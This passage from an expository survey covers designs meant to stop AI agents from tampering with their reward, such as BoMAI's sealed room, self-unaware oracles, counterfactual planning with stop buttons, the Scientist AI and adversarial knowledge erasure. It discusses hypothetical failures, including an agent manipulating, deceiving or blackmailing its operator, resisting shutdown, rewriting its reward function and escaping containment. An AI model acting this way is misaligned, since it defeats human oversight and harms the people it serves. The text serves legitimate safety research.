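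Such a severe penalty also slows learning. BoMAI would start with models too small to describe the room and would need overwhelming evidence before it accepted larger ones. The intelligence result still holds in the limit, but BoMAI could take an extremely long time to reach that level of intelligence.

### When the memory assumption could fail

A leak in the room would break the assumption that every accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true model. If outside events could affect the reward within the same episode, an accurate model would have to include that route. The true model would then not be benign, making it a counterexample.

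The assumption could also fail in a perfectly sealed room. It covers every accurate model, including those nobody has thought of, and a model only has to be *nearly* accurate to be a counterexample. Such a model might leave out some detail of the room and use the freed cells to represent outside events. Cohen and colleagues argue, but do not prove for all models, that modelling the room and the outside world takes more space than modelling the room alone. Their claim is plausible when the two models describe the room in the same way.

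They also looked for evidence on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a set of reinforcement learning test environments. For each of ten environments, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They used the width of its largest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory, and the number of state variables for the environment's size. The widths ranged from 8 and 20 in environments with two or three variables to 400 and 1,600 in two environments with 24.

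This is weak evidence because the agents' programmers had no particular reason to save memory, and the two largest environments have the same number of variables but differ fourfold in width. A trend across separate tasks is also little evidence about whether a compact exception exists. Cohen and colleagues present the exercise mainly to show that the assumption can be tested. They suggest comparing environments where one strictly contains the other, but they found no such data.

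### Before the limit

The theorem gives no time by which BoMAI will stop using dangerous models, but Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would be safe well before then. BoMAI would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could teach it this repeatedly. It would take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans in an outside world it never sees directly. This argument is reassuring about crude escape plans, though less so about the stored-number model, which also predicts no reward for steps after the door opens but allows earlier rewards to change.

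A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* questioned whether the theorem needed any special treatment of memory, since a bad model becomes less probable each time BoMAI acts on it and its prediction turns out wrong. This can happen only finitely often, so BoMAI would eventually stop acting on bad models even with an ordinary prior. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on BoMAI trying unsafe plans first. The exchange was about an earlier prior, but the objection applies to this one too. The memory penalty matters mainly before the limit, and no theorem covers that period.

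That earlier prior penalised computing time instead of memory. Paul Christiano pointed out that a model could work out its predictions for many episodes in advance and store them in a table, so the penalty would have no effect until long after BoMAI had become extremely capable. Cohen first revised this prior and later replaced it with the memory penalty.

The memory penalty had a smaller loophole of its own. A Turing machine has internal states as well as tapes, and it can store information in them without using any cells. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, therefore measure the memory of a machine with $S$ states as

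$$\ell + \log_2 S,$$

because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell. They also specify the prior in full and prove that its entropy is finite, as the intelligence result requires.

### Tampering inside the room

A benign model can let the reward depend on anything in the room, including the operator's mind. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to make the operator enter a reward of 1 by any means that works, whether a correct answer, a convincing wrong one or psychological manipulation. The operator is part of the reward channel, so manipulating him is a form of wireheading, and the memory penalty does not discourage it.

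In an early draft, Cohen described the agent itself as benign. Wei Dai objected that it would hack the operator's mind if it could. He also gave an example of a simpler failure, in which the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to answer no, because the episode ends if the operator leaves for the hospital.

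Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive the operator, but they don't consider this dangerous, because people could find the mistake and try again. A better-informed team could ask for a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument against it. This works only if the damage from a bad answer is limited. A commenter worried that an operator might leave with a harmful but very persuasive idea and spread it. Cohen thought a catastrophe unlikely, since BoMAI would have no incentive to produce one.

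They are more concerned about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat. They note that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after he leaves. But they also say that he might carry out BoMAI's plans unknowingly, and so wouldn't know what to avoid.

The definition of a benign model also has a gap. A model could predict a high reward whenever the operator forms an intention to tamper with the computer after leaving. The intention arises inside the room, so the model counts as benign, and it may need almost no extra memory. An agent that planned with this model would try to get the operator to form that intention. BoMAI's experience doesn't support such a model, but it doesn't count against it either if no operator has ever formed such an intention.

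Another commenter thought it helped that the operator was easy to manipulate. As long as manipulating him is the easiest way to get reward, BoMAI has no reason to attempt anything harder, such as attacking the electronics or escaping. Making him harder to fool would remove this protection. Cohen disagreed, saying that BoMAI is safe because it has no goals outside the box, which depends on the box being secure.

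The 2021 paper suggests two variants that reward correct answers more directly. In one, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In the other, BoMAI tries to improve the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator states a probability $q$ that some event will happen, and BoMAI's objective is the expected value of $\log q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't. BoMAI predicts the record of outcomes as if its own actions had no effect on it, so it has no incentive to rig the record. The designer imposes this second restriction directly instead of relying on a prior.

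Neither paper reports a working version of BoMAI. Nobody could build one as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and hope its design will be useful once people can approximate general intelligence efficiently. The short horizon is the easiest part to copy, and some later work limits how far ahead language models plan. But without a sealed room, an agent's actions can affect the outside world in ways that change its reward before the episode ends.

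## World models that leave out the agent itself

BoMAI's prior penalizes models of outside tampering without specifying anything to exclude. A more direct approach leaves the system itself out of its world model, so that it can't plan around the effects of its own output.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a *self-unaware oracle*, a question-answering system whose world model doesn't single out the system. A learning algorithm would search many possible models for the one that best predicts missing pieces of a large dataset, such as everything on the internet. People would then query the model through simple interface code. To find a cancer treatment, they might ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. If the scenario describes scientists combining two therapies, people can try that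 combination.

The model could contain a lot of information about computers and AI projects, and even newspaper stories about this oracle, but all of it would be in the third person. No variable would be labeled "me" or "my output". Byrnes compared this to Hume's point that you can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. He thought that you similarly can't derive a first-person perspective from any amount of third-person information.

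Byrnes argued that manipulation requires two kinds of knowledge. The system must represent both what it is writing, for example that it is putting a 1 in a certain register, and what follows, for example that a programmer will read the 1 and act differently. One could try to hide the consequences by removing every trace of the system's influence from its data, but Byrnes agreed with a critic that this would be very hard. The critic had worked for an advertising company that could narrow any record in its customer data down to about three people, even though the data met the legal standard for anonymisation. Byrnes wanted to remove the system's knowledge of its own outputs instead. Such a system could still describe how a persuasive answer would change a reader's mind, but it couldn't plan to give one.

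To enforce this, he imagined marking some variables in the program as part of the world model and others as facts about the running program, then proving that the two never mix.

Critics replied that nobody knows how to build such a system, or how to tell in advance whether a given system is one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better by knowing that it does, so a search for the best predictor may favour models that include themselves. Such a model could represent that it is a predictive model, probably running on some hardware, and then work out which hardware from news about AI projects, all without simulating itself in full. Proofs about labelled variables would not cover this, because the self-model would form inside the learned part, where nothing has a label.

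Byrnes first said that any program that computes a fixed output from its inputs would be self-unaware, but he withdrew this after a critic pointed out that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is also a deterministic program. He also withdrew his example of an idealised predictor that searches all computable models, because the model it selects might represent itself. His original claim about familiar kinds of predictor became a hope that designers could build in self-unawareness and verify it.

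An oracle is probably least likely to discover itself when all its data are older than it is, because the data then contain no traces of its answers. The risk grows if it keeps reading the news after a cancer cure it proposed has made headlines. Byrnes expected the oracle to model the famous oracle in the news as it would model anything else, and suggested asking it only about scenarios in which the researchers have no access to AI.

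### Selection without self-knowledge

Another objection was that a process can favour its own survival without representing itself. Evolution has no self-model, but it has produced organisms that protect themselves and gather resources.

Byrnes answered that it matters how an action comes about. A system may do something self-preserving by chance, a population of bacteria repeats chance actions that have helped it before, and a person can foresee the benefit and act on purpose. He argued that the oracle would preserve itself only by chance, because it would keep no record connecting its outputs with their results.

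But the selection can also happen outside the program. Suppose several organisations run oracles and shut down those whose answers they dislike. After some years, the surviving oracles will tend to give welcome answers, even though none of them represents its owner. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the features they like from one camera into the next, which people don't worry about. The comparison is reassuring as long as people can judge what they are copying, but few can check a forecast or a new drug design at a glance, so selecting for answers that please them slowly rewards persuasion.

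For wireheading, selection during training matters most. If developers trained a self-unaware system on reward from a camera, it could still learn to cover the lens, much as A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket. The oracle avoids this because its training compares its predictions with existing data, which its outputs cannot change. Much of the oracle's safety therefore comes from how it learns, and would remain even if it represented itself.

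Another criticism was that self-knowledge is the wrong thing to look for, because a program that chooses its text for the text's predicted effects is an agent regardless of what it records about itself. The same critic expected that once anyone had a powerful world model, somebody would soon build an agent around it.

### Planning in an edited copy of the world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that plans in a world deliberately made different from the real one. The agent learns a function $L$ that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the current state and an action. The designer uses $L$ to construct the *planning world*. The agent works out the best policy for the planning world, then takes the resulting action in the real world.

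One of his agents has a stop button that works in reality but does nothing in the planning world. Guarding the button gains the agent nothing in that world, so it has no direct reason to resist being stopped. It may still have an indirect reason. For example, an agent that plans to threaten people into making paperclips might predict that the threat will work better if it first blocks their way to the button.

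Another design lets people correct the agent's reward function through an input terminal. Let $i_t$ be the reward function that the terminal supplies at step $t$, and $x_t$ the state of everything else. An agent that plans in an accurate model maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, i_t(x_t, x_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the current reward function counts new paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips now, or it can use the step to type in a function that always returns $10^{10000}$. If it types in the new function, it gets no reward during that step and $10^{10000}$ in the next one. Even if people would stop it 99% of the time, the attempt has a far higher expected reward than making paperclips.

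In the edited planning world, the current function scores every future step:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, i_0(x_t, x_{t+1}).$$

Typing in a new function now results in 10 fewer paperclips and gains the agent nothing. The agent resembles the one of Everitt and colleagues' current-RF agents that plans as if its reward function would last forever.

Holtman accepts that such an agent could still learn about its own decisions. Its record lists each state and the action the agent took in it, so a second learning system could use the record to model the agent's policy. None of his planning worlds includes such a model. On his account, any learner has the data needed to model itself, and the designer chooses whether the planner uses that data.

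This answers the worry about a self-model that is a separate component, but the agent's computer is also a physical object in its surroundings. An accurate $L$ may represent that computer, and Holtman says his standard for adequate learning doesn't prevent this. The edit removes the effect of the terminal's future signal but leaves the terminal in the model, where the agent may see it as scrap metal for more paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and supply scrap closer by.

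The same gap leaves room for wireheading, because the agent can plan to alter the sensor that counts its paperclips or write a huge number into the computer's memory. Holtman responds by changing the reward. He caps it at, say, 5,000 per step, which limits any plan's total reward to some amount $B$. Alarms around the sensor and the computer trigger a penalty of 200 times $B$. A plan with a 99% chance of evading them then has an expected penalty of $0.01 \times 200B = 2B$, which is more than it could gain. The agent also shuts down if its best plan has a suspiciously high predicted score.

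If the model is a readable list of objects, the designer can also edit the hardware in it, for example by adding a strong barrier around the computer in the planning world only. But Holtman expects some learned models to be almost black boxes. Edits can also backfire. In his simulations for an earlier paper, the people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work, and this affected the agent's real-world behaviour in complicated ways.

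### When there is no separate planner

Counterfactual planning requires a world model that the designer can edit before the planner uses it, so it does not work for agents without one. It is also hard to apply to a large language model that acts as an agent, because the same network predicts consequences and produces actions. To remove a self-model from such a network, a developer would have to find that knowledge among the learned activations, as with attempts to hide facts about people from a network.

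Holtman considers learners without a world model. In theory, a developer could reward such a learner for taking exactly the action that a counterfactual planner would take. He warns that training might take impractically long, and the developer would also need a way to work out the planner's choices. He calls the stop-button design very straightforward to adapt to these learners, but does not show how. If training includes episodes in which a press cut the reward short, the learner can pick up a habit of avoiding presses, because it learns directly from a working button instead of planning in an edited world model where the button does nothing.

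Even a separate world model may not respond to an edit as intended. Holtman describes a model that predicts the agent's next move from information about the agent's hardware and does not use the action the planner is considering. This model fits the whole record because the hardware always produced the action the agent took. It fails only when the planner considers an action the hardware would not have produced. Holtman expects random exploration and a preference for simpler models to prevent this in most cases.

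### Scientist AI and consequence invariance

A more recent proposal lets the system represent itself but restricts how it learns. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call for a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, and has no goals to pursue in the world. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check the actions of less trustworthy agents.

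The central requirement is *consequence invariance*. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organisation LawZero, defines this as requiring the trained predictor, and every training update that produces it, to be the same whatever preferences anyone might have about the effects of its predictions. This rules out training for expected future performance, as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, in which feedback depends on what an output led to.

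*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also applies the rule to developers, who may not choose among saved versions of the predictor by how well its forecasts did after release. Developers can add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary facts for the predictor to explain.

The predictor may have both kinds of knowledge that Byrnes thought manipulation required. The 2026 design has variables for the predictor's own published answers, and the predictor can forecast the effects of publishing them. It still has no training incentive to cover a lens or flatter a judge, because its score depends on a fixed dataset. The rule also addresses selection without self-knowledge, provided that developers don't keep the versions whose answers proved popular, which would be hard for a company with customers.

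Removing this feedback does not stop a predictor from imitating people, who also deceive others and protect themselves. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to rewrite the training text so that it attributes each claim to a source. "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a certain person said so on a certain date, and the predictor would separately estimate whether the Earth is flat. They describe what this conversion must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. They also want to train the predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model.

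Forecasts that influence events are a harder case. Suppose a bank's customers read the predictor's forecasts. If the predictor publishes a 2% chance of a bank run, they stay calm and the chance is 2%. If it publishes 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a predictor rewarded for accuracy after the event could learn to pick whichever outcome is easier to predict.

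Fornasiere and colleagues would instead train the predictor on questions of the form "if you were to answer $q$, how probable would the event be?", for many values of $q$. Something outside the predictor must then choose between the consistent answers. They suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal answer about the future. If this means the more uncertain forecast, the rule would select 95%, which is closer to even odds than 2%, and publishing it would start the run. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to ordinary code outside the predictor, which may select the safer answer by a rule that people can inspect.

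Holtman's oracle avoids the choice by answering as if its readers would see a blank screen, so it would estimate the chance of a run among customers who had read no forecast. Both designs have to answer questions about situations that may never have occurred in their data. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of such answers an open problem.

### The case that training won't produce a hidden goal

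A training process that never rewards a goal might still produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues address this with a bound. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a safety check that the predictor itself performs, would make some specified harm too likely. Sort all the predictors that random initialisation could produce into groups with similar training loss, and let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. Let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

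$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The safety case depends on whether both numbers in the inequality, $R$ and $C$, are small. The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm would require many false "safe" verdicts that fit together, and random errors rarely do. $C$ should be small because training never rewards the harmful pattern. But one learned mechanism, such as a hidden goal, could produce all the false verdicts. Bengio and colleagues reply that the resulting pattern would still be rare among predictors with the same loss. However, gradient descent doesn't draw predictors at random from that group, and it may find some compact mechanisms much more often than their share of the group would suggest. $C$ includes that possibility, and nobody has measured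 $C$ for a capable network.

They also acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs it can't express as statements, which would make a hidden goal harder to find. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions or agents people build on top of the predictor.

### What each design asks of its designers

| Design | What it removes | Who must specify it | Evidence |
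|---|---|---|---|
| Self-unaware oracle | The model's concept of itself and its outputs | The designer, who must also check that learning has not restored it | Informal argument |
| Counterfactual planning | The effects of chosen mechanisms, such as a stop button, in the planning world | The designer, separately for each mechanism | Formal definitions, and simulations of an earlier agent with the same behaviour |
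| Scientist AI | Feedback from the effects of predictions | Whoever controls the data, the training and the choice of versions | A theorem whose main assumptions are untested |

Counterfactual planning is the most clearly specified of the three approaches, and its effect on incentives follows directly from the edited model. It is also the most piecemeal, since any sensor or safety device the designer overlooks stays in the planning world. Consequence invariance needs no list of dangerous concepts, and developers can check much of it by inspecting what enters the training process. That makes it easier to apply to a large network than a ban on self-knowledge, which concerns what the network has learned. As of March 2026, LawZero was still building and testing the components of its system.

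This restriction also prevents the Scientist AI from learning from the results of its own actions. Developers who want an agent that learns this way can train one separately and use the Scientist AI to block its harmful actions. That agent may still learn to tamper with its reward, and training will favour whatever forms of tampering the Scientist AI wrongly classifies as harmless.

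## Erasing knowledge from a learned representation

Amodei and colleagues suggested *adversarial blinding* to keep knowledge of the reward channel out of an agent's network. Training would penalise the network for carrying information about a chosen part of the environment, such as how the grader produces the reward. They compared this to cross-validation, which tests a model on data withheld from its training, and claimed only that it would make the reward difficult to hack.

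### Training against an adversary

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) presents a method of this kind for a different purpose, building classifiers whose decisions don't depend on a person's gender or race. Deleting the gender column from the data is not enough, because gender can be predicted from other columns.

Their system has an *encoder*, which turns each input into a representation $h$, and a *task head*, which predicts the desired answer from $h$. An *adversary* tries to predict the forbidden variable from the same $h$. In its simplest form, the encoder and task head are trained to solve

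$$\min \; L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{adversary}},$$

while the adversary minimises its own loss, $L_{\text{adversary}}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much task performance the designer will give up for erasure. An encoder that always outputs the same number would defeat the adversary completely, but the task loss rules that out. Edwards and Storkey also add a term for reconstructing the input from $h$, so that the representation stays useful for other tasks.

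They update the adversary and the rest of the system in turn. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) achieves the same effect with a *gradient-reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes $h$ through unchanged but multiplies the gradient flowing back by $-\lambda$, so the encoder changes to make the adversary worse.

Suppose a cleaning robot's encoder compresses its observations into one number, $h = m + wg$. The variable $m$ is +1 if there is a mess ahead and −1 if there isn't, and $g$ is +1 if the grader's camera is on and −1 if it is off. $m$ and $g$ are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Training starts at $w = 0.5$. The adversary guesses $g$ by multiplying $h$ by a constant. The best constant is 0.4, which gives a mean squared error of 0.8, compared with 1 for always guessing 0.

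The slope of that error with respect to $w$ is −0.64, so a larger $w$ would help the adversary. The reversal layer flips the sign, so with $\lambda = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, the adversary's part of the update lowers $w$ from 0.5 to 0.436. The adversary then retrains, and the cycle repeats until $w$ is close to 0. By then $h$ contains almost nothing except $m$, and the task head's error has fallen from 0.2 to nearly 0. Erasure doesn't hurt task performance in this case because the task doesn't depend on the camera. If it did, the two losses would push $w$ in opposite directions.

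Edwards and Storkey found that the encoder gets only a weak signal if the adversary is too good, and an uninformative one if it is too poor. Their method still achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and discrimination than an earlier method in most settings, on census data with gender hidden and on hospital data with race hidden.

A robot blinded in this way could not tell whether the camera was on, so its plans could not depend on the camera's state. It could still learn to switch the camera off out of habit, because the reward affects the policy through the training update whether or not $h$ contains $g$.

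### Erasing everything outside the task

*Censoring out-of-domain representations*, an idea from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, extends the method from one variable to everything outside an agent's task. A system with good general reasoning may solve a narrow task in ways that go beyond it, such as altering its own sensors or manipulating people. Such actions are hard to forbid if nobody can define the task's boundary precisely, so the proposal restricts the agent's knowledge instead. Additional networks are trained to extract information about things outside the task from the agent's activations, and reversed gradients erase that information.

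Erasing all outside knowledge could ruin the agent's performance, so the proposal allows as much as a known-safe model of the outside world already has. One way to write this is to replace the adversary's term with a penalty of

$$\lambda \max(0,\; L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{adversary}}).$$

If the safe model predicts the next word of a conversation with a loss of 3.0, and an adversary reading the agent's activations gets 2.6, the penalty applies to the difference of 0.4. The erasure stops once the adversary's loss is no lower than 3.0.

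The proposal gives three possible tasks:

- An agent plays interactive fiction games well, but understands human psychology no better than a baseline language model does. The test is whether it can predict text conversations between people.
- An agent improves a social network's newsfeed, as measured by analytics data, with the same limit on psychology.
- An agent does engineering or chemistry inside a sealed box and learns nothing about the world outside beyond a simple model. Its own hardware is outside the box, so this limit covers the hardware too.

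One commenter replied that the adversary needs a very specific definition of what lies outside the domain. Without one, the agent will find the best solution that avoids the particular facts the adversary tests for. For instance, an agent blocked from knowing about the camera could still learn about the cable and the grading script. The original method can target a few specific facts the designer has in mind, but the commenter saw no good way to censor everything else.

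Another participant conceded that the method isn't robust to extremely capable systems. It makes learning about the outside less attractive to the agent, but not impossible. In the sealed-box example, the agent might have a strong incentive to learn obvious facts about what is just outside the box, and a weaker incentive to learn distant or subtle facts before it knows the nearby ones.

A list of permitted knowledge would be safer than a list of forbidden knowledge, because anything the designer forgot to list would be erased by default. A commenter sketched a design with two networks. One would censor everything, for example by preventing the agent from predicting its own inputs, and the other would stop the first from removing anything relevant to the permitted subject. Someone would still have to supply data that define the subject, and the data might imply a domain that is too wide or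 too narrow. The commenter suggested a test on a translation system trained on languages A and B and on B and C, which can then translate between A and C without being trained to. Researchers could block translation from A to C and see whether translation from C to A disappears too.

### Keeping out knowledge of people

Two of the workshop's three tasks are meant to limit what the agent knows about human psychology. Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and MIRI, argue for this more broadly in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They are wary of systems that model how people judge things, such as one that accurately predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome.

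Their main argument is that people can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI has no model of them. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network, and the design looks good to its reviewers. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, the design probably looks good because it is good. If the AI also has a model of the reviewers, it may have produced something that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge less well when students have studied past papers instead of the subject.

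The argument applies directly to wireheading when people's judgments are part of the reward channel. An accurate model of the judges also shows where they make mistakes, and Kumar and Garrabrant think a system with such a model is only a small design change away from one that manipulates people. A bug in such a system would also do more damage. For example, if a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, a system built to solve puzzles would probably do less harm than one built to satisfy human preferences.

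Kumar and Garrabrant admit that avoiding human models is hard. Even the description of a transit network design task contains information about the people who will use the network, and abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. It is also unclear how to use a system that proves theorems but has no information about what humans want to bring about a better future. Modelling people may be the best way to perform well at many tasks. Removing human models could also make oversight harder, since a system trained under close human supervision has an incentive to learn about its supervisors. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in virtual worlds would be much less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. That advice is difficult to reconcile with language models, which learn mostly from human writing.

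Paul Christiano analysed a narrower use of the idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). He worried that a question-answering system might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. Both policies can score equally well in training. If the system knew too little about people to predict them, it might have to answer honestly.

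He gave two reasons to doubt this. First, the system could learn from human artefacts how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them, and use this to predict their answers. Second, training the system to answer questions already provides enough information to work out the model of the world that people use. The system could then learn to translate from its own model into the human one and report what people would believe, so hiding other facts about people doesn't help.

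Christiano objected more broadly to "security through obscurity". A method that depends on the system's ignorance gets weaker over time, because the system grows more capable while the hidden facts stay the same. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people and its own training well.

The discussion under his post raised a problem with the adversary. An adversary that already knows a fact can't test whether a network has forgotten it. Gender differs from person to person, so the adversary has to read it from each representation. But facts about human nature are the same in every example, so an adversary trained to answer questions about people could learn the answers itself and give them without using the representation. Giving the adversary little time or computing power would prevent this, but the network might then store its knowledge in a form that a weak adversary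 can't read.

The same problem applies to reward channels. An adversary can test for whether the camera is on, which varies from moment to moment, but not for the fact that covering the lens raises the score, which is constant in the robot's world. A designer could make this fact vary by training the robot in many simulated worlds, including some where covering the lens has no effect or lowers the score. But knowing which kind of world it is in would then help the robot earn reward, so the task loss would favor keeping the information that the erasure is meant to remove.

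### Whether erased information stays erased

The available experiments mostly hide demographic facts from classifiers rather than reward channels from agents. They are still informative because they test an easier case, in which the forbidden variable is well defined and easy to label.

Elazar and Goldberg trained a network on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They also trained its encoder to hide the tweet author's race, gender or age from an adversary. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was about 50%, so the encoder appeared to have hidden the attribute.

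They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same representations. In the run that hid race from the sentiment classifier, the adversary scored 49.0% and the new classifier 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier scored 59.7%.

| Task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
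|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The method removed some of the information, but the adversary's own score did not reliably indicate how much. A likely reason is that the encoder only has to lower the current adversary's score, which it can do by encoding the information in a form that adversary cannot detect.

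Elazar and Goldberg tried strengthening the adversary with up to 8,000 hidden units, larger values of $\lambda$ and several adversaries at once. No setting worked best everywhere, and none prevented leakage completely. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment encoder to 54.8%, but with ten, the network couldn't learn its main task at all. Later work found similar limits. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may recover information that a weak one missed, and *Overlearning reveals sensitive attributes* (2020) found that censored models either failed at their tasks or still leaked.

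#### Exact erasure for linear probes

Erasure can be exact if the only aim is to defeat *linear* probes, which predict from a weighted sum of the activations. No linear probe can beat a constant guess if the average representation is the same whether the forbidden variable $z$ is 0 or 1. *LEACE* (2023) gives formulas that achieve this with the smallest possible change to the representation. When $z$ is known for every example, the formula for a yes-or-no variable reduces to

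$$h' = h - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)(z - p),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two groups' averages and $p$ is the share of examples with $z = 1$. If the averages are 3 and 1 and the groups are equally large, the formula subtracts 1 from every member of one group and adds 1 to every member of the other. Both then average 2. The more practical version doesn't need $z$ once it has been fitted. It removes a single direction from the representation. The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used for fitting.

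Activations can reveal whether the camera is on even if their averages are the same when it is on and off. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and the camera is on exactly when they have the same sign. Each activation averages 0 in both cases, so a linear probe learns nothing, but the product of the two is +1 when the camera is on and −1 when it is off. A neural network can easily compute this product, and the later layers of an agent's own network could too.

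Researchers have therefore looked for erasure that also resists nonlinear probes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, show that a suitable classifier can still partly recover gender after earlier nonlinear methods have been applied. Their method reduces a statistical measure of dependence in small steps, which lets them track how much task performance is lost at each step. It kept more performance at every level of erasure than the methods they compared it with, and it lost less with more capable language models, whose representations separate different kinds of information more cleanly.

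Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which nonlinear erasure is complete. The encoder must produce a representation that is statistically independent of the forbidden variable, and a decoder given both this representation and the forbidden variable must reconstruct the original exactly. If both conditions hold, the representation loses all information about the forbidden variable and keeps everything else. Training isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes that the forbidden variable is independent of everything worth keeping. Simai and colleagues note that without this assumption, perfect erasure and perfect preservation may be incompatible, although small departures from it did little damage in their simulation.

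#### When the task and the secret are related

That assumption is a serious obstacle for reward channels, because a good channel should track the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for linear erasure. In one example, a hospital wants to share chest X-ray data for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing which patients had a chest tube, but patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have one.

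The conflict follows from comparing averages. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average representations of patients with and without a collapsed lung, and suppose that, within each diagnosis, having a tube makes no difference to the average. If $\pi_1$ is the share of tube patients who have a collapsed lung, and $\pi_0$ the share among everyone else, the averages of the two tube groups differ by

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

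With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is 60% of the difference between the diagnoses. Population-wide erasure must reduce this gap to zero, which it can do only by removing the linear signal for the diagnosis or by creating differences, detectable by a probe, between tube and non-tube patients with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues found the second kind of leakage. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, it persisted after LEACE in all four image models. On the X-rays, an attack across all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, so an ordinary audit might have passed the data as safe, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their remedy, erasing separately within each diagnosis, restored most of the lost accuracy but leaves whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

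For a cleaning robot, the diagnosis corresponds to a mess on the floor and the tube to a mess in the camera image. The two nearly always occur together in ordinary operation, so erasing everything that predicts the image would also erase most of what the robot knows about the floor. Erasing only the information about the image that the floor doesn't explain would leave the robot able to do its task, but this requires labels for the actual messes, including cases where the camera is wrong. A designer with enough of those labels could use them to build a better reward.

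#### Learning it again

Even successful erasure may not survive further training. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) used a small model whose stored knowledge the researchers could inspect. A little training on examples of an erased fact restored it, whichever erasure technique they had used. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) found that retraining also recovers knowledge erased from language models by existing methods, partly because these methods don't remove what the model stores in its representations of individual words. Editing those representations as well reduced the regained accuracy by up to 33%, but much of it was still recoverable.

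An agent that keeps learning from reward gets this retraining during normal operation. Every time it accidentally interferes with the channel and scores well, it receives another example of the connection its designer tried to erase. Freezing the network after erasure would stop this, but the agent could no longer learn from its mistakes. An agent with a memory or a long text input could also rediscover the connection without any change to its weights.

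## Language models that can learn about their own reward

Erasing an agent's knowledge of its reward channel makes sense only if the agent has that knowledge and acts on it. A language model almost certainly has some before reinforcement learning begins, because the human-written text it learned from includes a great deal about reward functions, graders and software tests. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then makes the model pursue reward.

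### Does training produce agents that pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. He expects few trained agents to fit this description, because of what reward does inside a training algorithm.

Turner's essay covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. Reward changes the agent even if the agent never thinks about reward. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's associations with pleasure.

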